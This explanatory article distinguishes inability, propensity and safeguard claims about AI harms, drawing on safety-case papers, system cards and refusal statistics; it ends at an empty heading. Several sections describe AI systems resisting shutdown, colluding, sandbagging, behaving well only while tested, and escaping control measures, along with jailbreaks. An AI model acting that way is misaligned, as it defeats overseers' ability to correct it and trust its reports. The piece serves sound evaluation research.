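# Cannot, would not, or is prevented: three kinds of AI safety claim and the evidence each needs

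## What the three kinds of safety claim are and where the distinction came from

An AI safety claim is a statement that an AI system will not cause some serious harm. The company that built the system usually makes the claim, often at release, but government institutes and outside testers make them too. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. People who call such a system safe may mean that it cannot do the harm, that it could but would not, or that something outside it prevents the harm. Each meaning needs its own evidence, and good evidence for one can be worthless for another.

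Take the harm of helping somebody make a dangerous pathogen. A company that had looked into this could truthfully report any of the following about its chatbot:

- Specialists spent weeks trying to get useful help out of the model, with every protection switched off, and it kept getting the crucial steps wrong.
- The model can produce useful instructions, but it declines when people ask for them.
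- The model will sometimes produce the instructions, but a separate program reads each conversation and cuts off the dangerous ones before the user sees anything.

Any of these claims could be shortened to "the model is safe", but they have different consequences if a thief copies the model and runs it at home. If the model cannot help make a pathogen, the thief is no closer to having one. If it can help but refuses, the thief can try to train it to stop refusing. If the protection was a separate program, the thief can run the model without it.

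An *inability claim* is the claim that a model cannot cause a given harm in any realistic setting, even with its safeguards off and its users trying their hardest. A *propensity claim* is the claim that a model could cause the harm but would not, because of how it behaves. A *safeguard claim* is the claim that measures outside the model, such as filters, monitoring or limits on access, prevent the harm. *Capability* is what a model can do when testers draw out its full ability, and *propensity* is how likely it is to act in a given way when it is able to. Propensity is closer to a failure rate, so "would not" does not imply that the model has scruples. A model with a low propensity to give pathogen advice is one that rarely gives it when people ask.

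Each of these claims is about a particular harm. The same model may be unable to help with a pathogen but decline to write a fraudulent email that it could write. So there is little point in asking which kind of claim applies to a model in general.

### The model and the service around it

Strictly speaking, the model is the set of trained parameters (also called weights), a very large file of numbers that training has adjusted. Most users never handle that file. They use a service in which the model runs on the company's computers behind a login, perhaps with a search engine attached, with filters on inputs and outputs and staff who look into suspicious accounts. In *Safety Cases*, a report on how a developer could justify releasing an advanced system, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this larger whole the "macrosystem". Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of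 GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing the terms of deployment.

Evaluators can easily test the service and report on the model, or the reverse. Someone who tries a public chatbot and gets nothing harmful learns something about the service, but can't tell whether the model lacked the ability, declined, or was blocked by a *classifier* (a separate program that reads a model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones). The service can also add ability. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of published research, gives the example of a model with internet access, which is more capable in various ways, including harmful ones, and so needs different and probably stricter tests than the same model without it. An inability claim based on tests of the model alone may therefore no longer hold once the company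 connects a browser.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. *Refusal training* makes a model decline harmful requests, though it may still have the underlying ability. This training changes the model's parameters, so its effects are part of the model itself, and a claim that rests on it is a propensity claim. Usage varies, though, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, count reinforcement learning, a common way of training models to behave as their developers intend, among "model-level safeguards". An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so that anyone can run and alter it. Users of such a model do not have to go through the developer's service, so a safeguard claim covers only those who choose to keep the safeguards.

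*Elicitation* is drawing out a model's full ability in a test through prompting, tools or further training. Without it, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have long written them, and a definition that AI researchers often use comes from the British Ministry of Defence. Buhl and colleagues want every safety case to specify its setting, including whether the developer will release the weights or offer the model only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines.

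### Competence and performance

The idea that someone may fail a test despite having the ability it measures is much older than language models. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. Ordinary talk is full of false starts and changes of plan, but these can come from limited memory or wandering attention rather than ignorance of the grammar. Linguists therefore have to infer the underlying rules from imperfect speech.

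Psychologists who study infants and animals adopted the distinction because their subjects cannot explain why they failed. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes two cases with opposite outcomes. In the first, babies drop their toys as if they don't expect them to fall, but this could be because they have poor control of their hands. When researchers only had them watch a kind of puppet show, the babies stared measurably longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, which showed that they did expect unsupported objects to fall.

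The other case concerns a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers never learn to speak English, but that may only be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. So researchers placed Nim with a human family and taught him American Sign Language, which doesn't require a voice. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax, even with the vocal obstacle removed. Firestone argues that this makes it safer to conclude that the competence for language was missing.

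Firestone wrote about image recognition rather than pathogens, but the two cases apply closely to inability claims. Elicitation, like the puppet show for the babies, removes obstacles that could hide an ability. An inability claim has value when it resembles the finding about Nim, where the testers removed the obvious obstacles and the failure persisted. With language models, the obstacles can be mundane. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the format of the prompt, the way the software splits text into pieces, and limits on the length or form of the answer. It gives the example of a base model, one without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, taking a test of whether it can track another person's mistaken belief. The model could not reply in the required format, but the probabilities it assigned to the alternative answers may still show the relevant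 competence.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, who say the distinction is "frequently elided in evaluations of ML model capabilities". Researchers often treat good scores as competence and bad scores as a lack of it. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), add that when people do apply the distinction to language models, they almost always warn that a good score may come from a trick, and rarely that a bad score may hide an ability. Safety evaluations need the opposite emphasis, because the more harmful mistake is to take a bad score on a dangerous task as proof that the model can't do it.

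*Just aware enough* (2026) also reports Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability, under which a model has a capability to do something if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". The word "tries" matters because a model can fail without trying, and refusal training deliberately produces such failures. The older distinction has only two terms, so a model that declines to answer and a model whose answer a filter deletes are both classed as performing poorly. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs to tell these cases apart.

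### Tests of capability and tests of alignment

Much of that separation came in May 2023 with *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. The paper proposed two families of test for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Dangerous capability evaluations measure how far a model is *able* to cause such harm, and alignment evaluations measure its *propensity* to do so.

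Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, including finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, deceiving people, making plans over long periods, and helping to acquire weapons, for example by giving usable instructions for a biological one. Their alignment tests examine how the model behaves, including whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it, whether it resists being shut down, whether other AI systems can draw it into collusion against human interests, and whether it resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities. Because they treat this last item as a fact about the model's behavior, trained refusal falls on the propensity side, though many people would group it with filters as protection against misuse.

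Shevlane and colleagues combine the two families of tests in a rule of thumb. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. A capability test therefore assumes the worst about behaviour, so evidence that the model behaves well cannot improve its score. Shevlane and colleagues would still allow the release of such a model, but only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment tests, that it will behave as intended. The rule includes all three kinds of claim, although safeguards are a condition of release and have no family of tests of their own.

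They therefore advise testers to study a model both with and without the classifiers and tools that surround it, and to use prompting or fine-tuning to bring out latent abilities. They also recommend testing throughout development, because testers will probably learn little about the base model from results at the end, especially after fine-tuning for safety. A company that tests only the finished, refusal-trained model has mostly measured propensity rather than capability.

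Neither type of test is conclusive. Capability tests can miss abilities that nobody knows how to elicit. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to write out its reasoning step by step could improve its results significantly. They expect alignment tests to be even harder to build, because assurance about behaviour has to hold across a very wide range of situations. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is no evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. A model that can recognise a test might also behave well only because it is being tested.

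### The robber and the diamond

By early 2024 experts and legislators were asking developers to show that their systems were safe, without saying much about what that would involve. In March of that year, Clymer and colleagues tried to supply the detail. They sorted the possible arguments into four categories (inability, control, trustworthiness and deference) and introduced them with an analogy in which the AI system is a robber and the question is why one might be confident that the robber will not steal a diamond.

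If the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. This is the *inability* argument, and in their formulation it has to hold in any setting the system could realistically end up in, including unmonitored computers with plenty of processing power. A red team, made up of specialists who play the attacker, works out how users or the system itself could cause the harm if there were no restrictions. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real task. For a terrorist who wants a bioweapon recipe from a chatbot, their illustrative proxy is a set of questions about bioweapon development, with more than half answered correctly as the threshold for concern. The system has to fail such tasks even after fine-tuning on human demonstrations.

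Three further premises are easier to overlook. The fine-tuning must reliably draw out the ability. The red team must be roughly as good at finding strategies as the real adversaries. And the system must *stay* incapable for as long as it is in use, although it may learn, as infants do, or users may find better ways to equip it.

The robber may instead be in jail, unable to take the diamond though he could if he were free. A *control* argument has much the same form as an inability argument, but it also takes into account the developer's restrictions, such as isolation from the internet or a second "watchdog" model that checks what the first one does. The developer pessimistically assumes that some users and some models are pursuing their best available strategy for causing harm, then tries to show that the strategy fails against the restrictions. The argument assumes that nobody can steal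 the weights, because whoever has them can run the system without the restrictions.

The robber may also be honest, and leave the diamond alone even though he is able to steal it and the door is open. A *trustworthiness* argument uses tests of behaviour in a wide variety of circumstances to infer a general property, such as that the system never seriously disobeys the developer's rules. It must then show that this property will last after release. Clymer and colleagues see two main ways this can fail. Conditions of use may differ systematically from conditions of testing, as when the public collectively puts far more effort into jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its trained refusals) than the testers did. Rare inputs that never appeared in testing may also appear after release, when the system receives vastly more inputs. The hardest case to exclude is a system that behaves well only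 until it sees a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues compare it to a criminal who obeys the law while under investigation, and they think that strong trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems will probably need fundamental advances in research.

Finally, the head of the security service may give her word that the diamond is secure. In a *deference* argument, AI advisers judge whether other AI systems are safe, and people accept their verdict because the advisers are at least as reliable as human judges. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought existing systems were far from that reliable.

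Their vocabulary translates into the three kinds of claim fairly easily.

| Category in Clymer and colleagues | The robber | Kind of claim | Does it depend on keeping the weights secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | is an infant | Inability claim | No, though a published model needs a wider margin, because others can improve it |
| Control | is in jail | Safeguard claim, for the most part | Yes |
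| Trustworthiness | does not steal | Propensity claim | Yes |
| Deference | is harmless, on the word of the security chief | None of its own | Depends on what the advisers vouch for |

Control fits least well, because Clymer and colleagues include unlearning in it. Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, so it changes the model itself. They place resistance to jailbreaks under trustworthiness, in agreement with Shevlane and colleagues. Deference is not a separate kind of claim because it concerns who vouches for a system's safety. If an AI adviser reports that a system is safe, the system must still be safe because it can't do the harm, wouldn't do it, or is prevented from doing it. The adviser's own reliability also needs a trustworthiness argument, so every deference argument depends on a propensity claim.

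The analogy misleads in one respect, because a robber is one person and a company may run millions of copies of a model. Clymer and colleagues accept that nobody can demonstrate that every copy will always behave well, so they look for arrangements that survive individual failures, just as a car with independent brakes on each wheel can still stop if one fails. A trustworthiness argument for a real system is therefore a claim that most copies will behave well and monitor the others.

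### Why inability comes first

Clymer and colleagues order the four categories by when they expect developers to rely on them. As systems grow more powerful, they expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and in the end perhaps on deference. This order reflects how they grade each argument on its practicality, its maximum strength, and how powerful a system can become before the argument fails. They rate tests of dangerous capability "strong" on the first two, because developers could already run such tests and a system that fails by a wide margin is convincingly harmless. For example, nobody worries that GPT-2, a feeble OpenAI model from before GPT-3, will cause a catastrophe. They rate the tests "weak" on the third, because a system able to do half of the intellectual work in a large economy would probably also have some dangerous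 abilities, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running.

Control should last longer, because it only requires the system to be weaker than its restrictions. Clymer and colleagues expect it to fail when a system can devise escape plans that no red team has thought of, or does work so advanced that people cannot easily check it. A developer then has to rely on the system's behaviour and, once the systems and their surroundings become too complex for people to judge, on assessments by other AI systems.

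Buhl and colleagues reached a similar view in October 2024, paying more attention to what companies were already doing. They expected early safety cases to rest on inability because most of the parts needed for such a case already existed. Companies' published safety policies were built around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger measures. The documents released with new models arguably already made inability arguments implicitly. Capability tests also existed, and although experts disagreed about their validity, Buhl and colleagues thought the tests were plausibly adequate for the systems of the time.

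They sketch what such a case might contain. The developer defines unacceptable risk as at least a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand or more people. It then argues that the model stays below a set of capability red lines, and so could not cause such an event even if it tried. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for a certain amount of additional training. Once the model's abilities outgrow that allowance, the inability claim expires and the developer has to write a new case.

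If capabilities keep rising, some model will cross a red line, and the claim that it cannot cause the harm will be false. The developer must then argue that the model will not use the ability for harm, or that safeguards will hold. Buhl and colleagues regard this as a worse position because in 2024 there were no well-established methods for supporting these arguments and nobody had tried them under real conditions, and because models will be more dangerous by the time developers need them. Behavioural evidence may also get weaker, since a capable system might change its behaviour to pass a test. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect safety cases to depend more and more on an understanding of models' inner workings that developers do not yet have. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took the same position when describing its own work on safety cases. It said that arguments from capability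 tests were enough for the models of the time, which lacked the abilities needed for risks such as an irreversible loss of human control, but that much more capable models might need other types of argument.

These forecasts date from 2024, and some parts are firmer than others. Almost by definition, an inability claim fails once the model has the ability. When that happens depends on the harm, and a model could gain dangerous abilities in hacking well before it does so with pathogens. The order of the later stages is much more of a guess. Clymer and colleagues put control before trustworthiness, while Buhl and colleagues give no order. Their hypothetical system has all three kinds of protection from the start. Its developer has trained it to be harmless, customers can reach it only through an API, and an AI assistant flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The case for its safety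 need not rely on these protections as long as the model stays below the red lines.

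## How to tell which kind of claim a statement makes

Developers rarely label their safety statements by kind, but two questions will sort most of them.

1. Would the statement still hold with every external safeguard switched off? If not, it is a safeguard claim.
2. If it would, would it also hold if somebody did their best to draw the harm out of the model, including by retraining it? If so, it is an inability claim. If not, it is a propensity claim.

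A safeguard is external if the thief who copies the weights and runs the model at home would not get it. Filters, monitoring, account bans and limits on access are external because they stay with the company, but refusal training is not, because its effects are in the weights. Occasionally a developer has already set up a similar comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model. (A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its tests, and Claude is Anthropic's family of models.) Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. If Mythos 5.1 will do something harmful that Fable 5.1 won't, then the statement that Fable 5.1 is safe in that respect is a safeguard claim.

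There has to be a limit on how far testers go to draw out a harm. With enough data and computing power, somebody could probably teach almost any model almost anything, but by then they would have supplied the dangerous knowledge themselves. This is one reason to restrict the question to realistic settings, as Clymer and colleagues do. They consider supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of the task done properly, the best retraining test available in 2024. If a model still fails after that, they count it as strong evidence of inability, at least for the strategies that the examples covered. They would like testers to try other methods too, such as reinforcement learning, but think a failure there is weaker evidence. To draw out a harm that the model might cause on its own initiative, such as sabotaging its developer's research, testers tell or train the model to try.

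Readers should classify a statement by the evidence behind it, whatever verb the company chose. Suppose a company writes that its model "cannot" explain how to make a nerve agent, but it tested only the finished model, which declined every time. Nobody knows whether the model would explain it if someone made a serious attempt to draw the answer out, so readers should treat the statement as a propensity claim until someone has tried.

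### The Claude Opus 5.5 system card

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is good practice material because it contains all three kinds of claim, often in neighbouring sentences.

| What Anthropic states | Does it hold with safeguards off? | Does it hold against best efforts? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks "CB-2" capabilities (novel chemical and biological weapons) | Yes | Yes, if the tests drew out its full ability | Inability |
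| There is "no indication" that it can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | Only as far as the testers looked | Inability, in a weak form |
| It refuses malicious agent tasks at a certain rate, without production safeguards | Yes | No | Propensity |
| Its cyber safeguards are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 | No | Does not arise | Safeguard |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low" | In part | In part | All three combined |

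Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities. CB-1 covers the synthesis of existing weapons, and CB-2 covers the synthesis of novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. This gives up any claim that the model cannot help with existing weapons, so protection has to come from the model's refusals or from outside the model. Anthropic says it is deploying the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

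The CB-2 half is an inability claim. Anthropic supports it by saying that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and that these limit the model's ability to stand in for scarce human experts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi discusses the card for a later model, Mythos 5.2, and quotes a description of weaknesses that Anthropic also saw in previous models. The model cites literature that is only superficially relevant and overestimates the novelty of small variations on existing work. These look like failures of judgement rather than refusals to help, so they are the right sort of evidence for inability.

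The margin is harder to assess. In the exercise that thezvi quotes, graders estimated how long people would need to reproduce the participants' submissions without the model. They estimated 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2, although no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 stays below CB-2 but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what number would have crossed the threshold. This matters for classifying claims as well as for safety, because "the model cannot do this" is hard to check unless the company says what result would count as doing it.

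Anthropic reports "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive hacking capabilities. This is a claim about what the model can do, so it would still apply with the safeguards off. But it rests on a search, so its strength depends on how thoroughly the testers looked, and it covers only novel capabilities. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card, so the statement doesn't mean the model is bad at hacking.

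The sentences that follow are about safeguards. Anthropic says that the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 are comparably robust to those on Fable 5.1, that it has temporarily chosen a wider margin against jailbreaks while it reduces the classifiers' false positives, and that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Jailbreak" can mean getting a model past its trained refusals, which tests a propensity claim, or getting past a classifier, which tests a safeguard claim. Anthropic discusses these jailbreaks together with its classifiers, so its statements about them are safeguard claims.

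System cards often make comparisons like "comparably robust". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Fable 5. The kind of claim such a comparison makes, and its strength, depend on what the company established about the other model. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1's weaknesses in biology, the statement that Opus 5.5 shares them is less reassuring than it sounds.

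Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Because the production safeguards were off, these rates describe the model itself. Retraining aimed at removing refusals would change them, so they are evidence about propensity, and here that evidence is unfavourable. The customer's actual risk may be lower than the rates suggest, since the production service includes those safeguards.

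Another test in the same part of the card measured ability. Anthropic scored how effectively a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, which had reduced safety training, could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Reducing the safety training removes much of the model's reluctance, so this score comes closer to measuring capability than the refusal rates do.

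The summary's statement about AI research is an inability claim. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 remains far from substituting for its research staff, partly because internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. Unusually, those measures come from everyday work as well as formal tests. Researchers who want to finish sooner have good reason to get the most out of the model, so ordinary use probably serves partly as elicitation. Such a claim may soon become outdated, though. thezvi reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, but he thinks that model was close enough in ability to Mythos 5.2 to cast doubt on Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.2.

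### What goes into "low"

The misalignment sentence is the hardest to sort. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from it as "low" and refers readers to its August risk report. The eight numbered claims in the argument of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divide fairly well by kind.

One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is roughly an inability claim, though a model's ability to act unnoticed also depends on how closely people are watching. Three more are about propensity: that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. Two others are safeguard claims about how likely it is that something would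 mitigate a catastrophe if the model did misbehave. The measures Anthropic describes include monitoring of internal use, sandboxes (closed environments in which the model runs), and reviews of code changes. The remaining two concern whether Anthropic has thought of the right threats and whether somebody could deliberately build misalignment into a model.

Without the monitoring and the sandboxes, the safeguard claims would fail and the other claims would have to support "low" by themselves, which they might be able to do. The procedure gives only one label when applied to the whole sentence, so it is better to classify each part separately. This also shows which part the conclusion depends on most. Anthropic calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" but its mitigation only "somewhat likely", so confidence about this danger depends mainly on the claim that the model would not misbehave.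 Anthropic acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, which would weaken the inability claim. It also acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than it believes, which would mainly weaken the evidence about propensity.

In July, Anthropic still described Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low". A reader who knows only that the label is now "low" can't tell whether the models became more capable, started to behave worse, or got past a safeguard.

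### Where refusal and unlearning belong

Sources differ most on how to classify refusal, and each has a reason. Clymer and colleagues are justified in classifying resistance to jailbreaks under trustworthiness, because a model can meaningfully refuse only what it could otherwise do.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) group claims differently. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, their review of 112 studies led from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, proposes labelling claims as assertion-based, constraint-based or capability-based. It puts refusal in the same group as intrinsic limits on what a model can do. This makes sense if the aim is to separate what is in the model from what surrounds it, since refusal and ignorance are both in the weights. Lee and colleagues also say that their categories are ways of looking at an argument and can legitimately overlap.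 That is reasonable for someone assembling a safety case, but less helpful to someone working out what would happen if the weights leaked.

Under the two questions, refusal is a matter of propensity, because it remains when the filters are off and can disappear when somebody retrains the model. Developers often call refusal training a safeguard, as Buhl and colleagues in effect did. This is natural inside a company, where staff add refusals for the same purpose as filters and think of both as layers of one defence.

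Counting a refusal as inability is the most harmful mistake. Suppose testers put 100 questions about weapons development to a finished model, which answers 20 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 70. It scores 20 percent, well below a threshold of 50 percent, but it was right on two thirds of the questions it attempted. It might not do as well on all 100, since it may have declined the harder questions. To find out, the testers would need a version that doesn't refuse.

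If the company treats the 20 percent score as a measure of the model's ability, it will conclude that the model is below the capability threshold and may leave out the safeguards required above it. The company would then be relying on refusal alone without knowing it. Publishing the weights based on that score would be worse, because outsiders could retrain the model not to refuse. The mistake also distorts comparisons between versions, since a new model that refuses less often will seem to have gained an ability that its predecessor already had.

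Anthropic has looked for this error in its own tests. According to the company's account, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations of an earlier model and had a model grade them for refusals or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The sample included transcripts from partially trained versions as well as the final one. Anthropic called the check "lightweight". It can find refusals that appear in the transcript, but a model that deliberately gave poor answers without saying so would be harder to catch.

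Calling refusal a safeguard makes the phrase "with safeguards off" ambiguous. Anthropic ran its agent tests for Opus 5.5 with the production safeguards off but the refusal training intact, whereas its influence-campaign test used a variant with reduced safety training. Anyone who reads that a model was tested "without safeguards" therefore needs to know which ones were missing. The result describes how the model behaves if only the filters were off, and is evidence of what it can do if the refusals were gone as well.

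Some protections change the model's behaviour from outside. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and that it could improve in some areas of child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with both problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, the standing instructions its chat service gives the model, and said it was working on both in training for future releases. The model behaves better with the new instructions, but the improvement disappears without them, so a claim that relies on it is a safeguard claim. A business that builds its own product on the model, with its own instructions, may not get the benefit.

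Unlearning is in some ways the reverse of this. Clymer and colleagues list it under control, presumably because the developer restricts the system by removing knowledge. But a model that has really lost the knowledge will lack it wherever it runs, so unlearning passes the safeguards-off question. The kind of claim then depends on how hard the knowledge is to restore. If a little retraining restores it, the knowledge was still there and the claim is about propensity, as with refusal. If restoring it takes as much work as teaching the model from nothing, the claim is about inability. Whether existing methods achieve this is a separate question that needs evidence for each model.

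Whether a reader classifies the removal of a capability as inability or control matters if the model's weights leak. A control argument fails once that happens, so classifying a successful removal as control gives it too little credit. But a reader who classifies a shallow removal as inability will keep trusting it even after a thief has retrained the model to restore the capability.

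## Evidence that a model cannot do harm

If someone steals a model's weights, only its inability to do harm still protects people. But testers observe only that the model failed certain tasks under certain conditions before its release. The developer has to argue in six steps from those failures to a conclusion about what anyone might do with the model later.

1. List the routes by which the model could lead to the harm.
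2. Choose proxy tasks for each route.
3. Elicit the model's full ability on those tasks, with fine-tuning and tools.
4. Show that the model still fails, and by how much.
5. Argue that the testers were about as good as the real attackers would be.
6. Argue that the model will go on failing for as long as people use it.

Clymer and colleagues describe these steps in general terms. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies them to one harm, hacking, and provides a template that developers could fill in with their own results.

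### A worked example from hacking

The template starts from a broad claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and splits it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. The narrowest claims are statements such as "the model did not score higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on this set of tasks". Every split needs a supporting claim that it left nothing out. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

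Goemans and colleagues describe each route to harm by an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a technical person with no security background looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer has to show that the model doesn't raise this person to the next tier, the cybersecurity apprentice. There are too many combinations of attacker, method and target to test, so they tell developers to test at least the "easiest" ones, which need the least sophisticated abilities. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with anything harder. This assumes that the tasks people find harder are also harder for models, which may not be true.

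This approach only works for attacks that somebody can describe in advance. For new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They point out that harm could spread faster than the monitoring can catch it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Monitoring and withdrawal are also external measures, so part of this "inability" case is really a safeguard claim. That part would fail if the weights leaked, because neither measure works on a stolen copy.

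The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. Software can grade them by checking whether the player found the string. The template uses one set for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. To interpret the scores, the testers also need to know how a non-expert and an apprentice would do with only a search engine. Experiments with real people are the best way to find out, although volunteers in a study may be less determined than criminals. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters, that testers under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model happens to do badly, and that separate scores may miss what a model can do when it combines its skills.

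In a test, a person can work through the tasks by chatting with the model, or the model can work alone as an agent, perhaps with hints. Developers need the agent tests because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than the attacker would by asking the model questions.

How hard the testers should try depends on whom they are imitating. For sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want the testers to refine the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, write supporting software, and fine-tune the model on relevant data. They should continue until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement. They can also follow public leaderboards to learn which techniques work on similar models. Even so, a state's hackers might have a private collection of software flaws, which would give them better training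 examples and could let them get more out of the model than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues therefore set the threshold conservatively, so that a model somewhat more capable than its test results suggest still isn't dangerous. This makes steps 5 and 6 depend heavily on the margin in step 4. If a developer reports that a model failed the tests but gives no margin, readers can't judge whether the claim will still hold when better tools are available.

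The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities. This would help because small doubts about individual claims add up. For example, if a safety case needs ten independent claims and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. If one of the claims is false, the model could still be harmless, but the case would no longer establish that.

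### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose testers give a model 60 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the usual 95 percent upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

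If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is about 4.9 percent. If the true rate were any higher, 60 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the bound.

An attacker may be able to try more than once, which is why the last column of this table matters.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
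|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | over 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

Even after failing 60 times in a row, a model could still be likely to succeed at least once in 20 more attempts. How much this matters depends on the harm. A hacker can usually tell straight away whether an attack has worked and can run it again. Somebody following a faulty laboratory protocol may need weeks to discover that it doesn't work, and may never learn which step was wrong.

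The attempts also have to be independent, and often they aren't. If the testers ran six tasks ten times each, and the model lacks some knowledge that every task requires, the repeats add very little evidence. Counting the six tasks as the sample raises the upper bound to about 39 percent.

More attempts make the bound smaller, but the bound applies only to the chance that the model succeeds at this task, set up in this way. It doesn't account for weak elicitation, a proxy task that fails to represent the real one, or better tools that arrive after the test.

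Refusals are the simplest cause of that last problem, and OpenAI has published figures that show the size of the effect. In October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2 percent of the questions and got 63.3 percent right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent and got 78.3 percent right. Astra scored 15 points lower with the same weights, so its score would have been a poor guide to what those weights can do.

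OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85.0 percent, above the 80 percent that OpenAI takes as a sign of "High" capability in biology. The method probably overstates the model's knowledge, since the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong, but for an inability claim it is better to overestimate capability than to underestimate it.

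Access to tools also changes scores. Infobae reports that on the same day, OpenAI lowered one of Astra's published biology results from 61.6 to 59.2 percent because the original run had web search switched on, while the models in the comparison had no web search.

### Beginners in a laboratory

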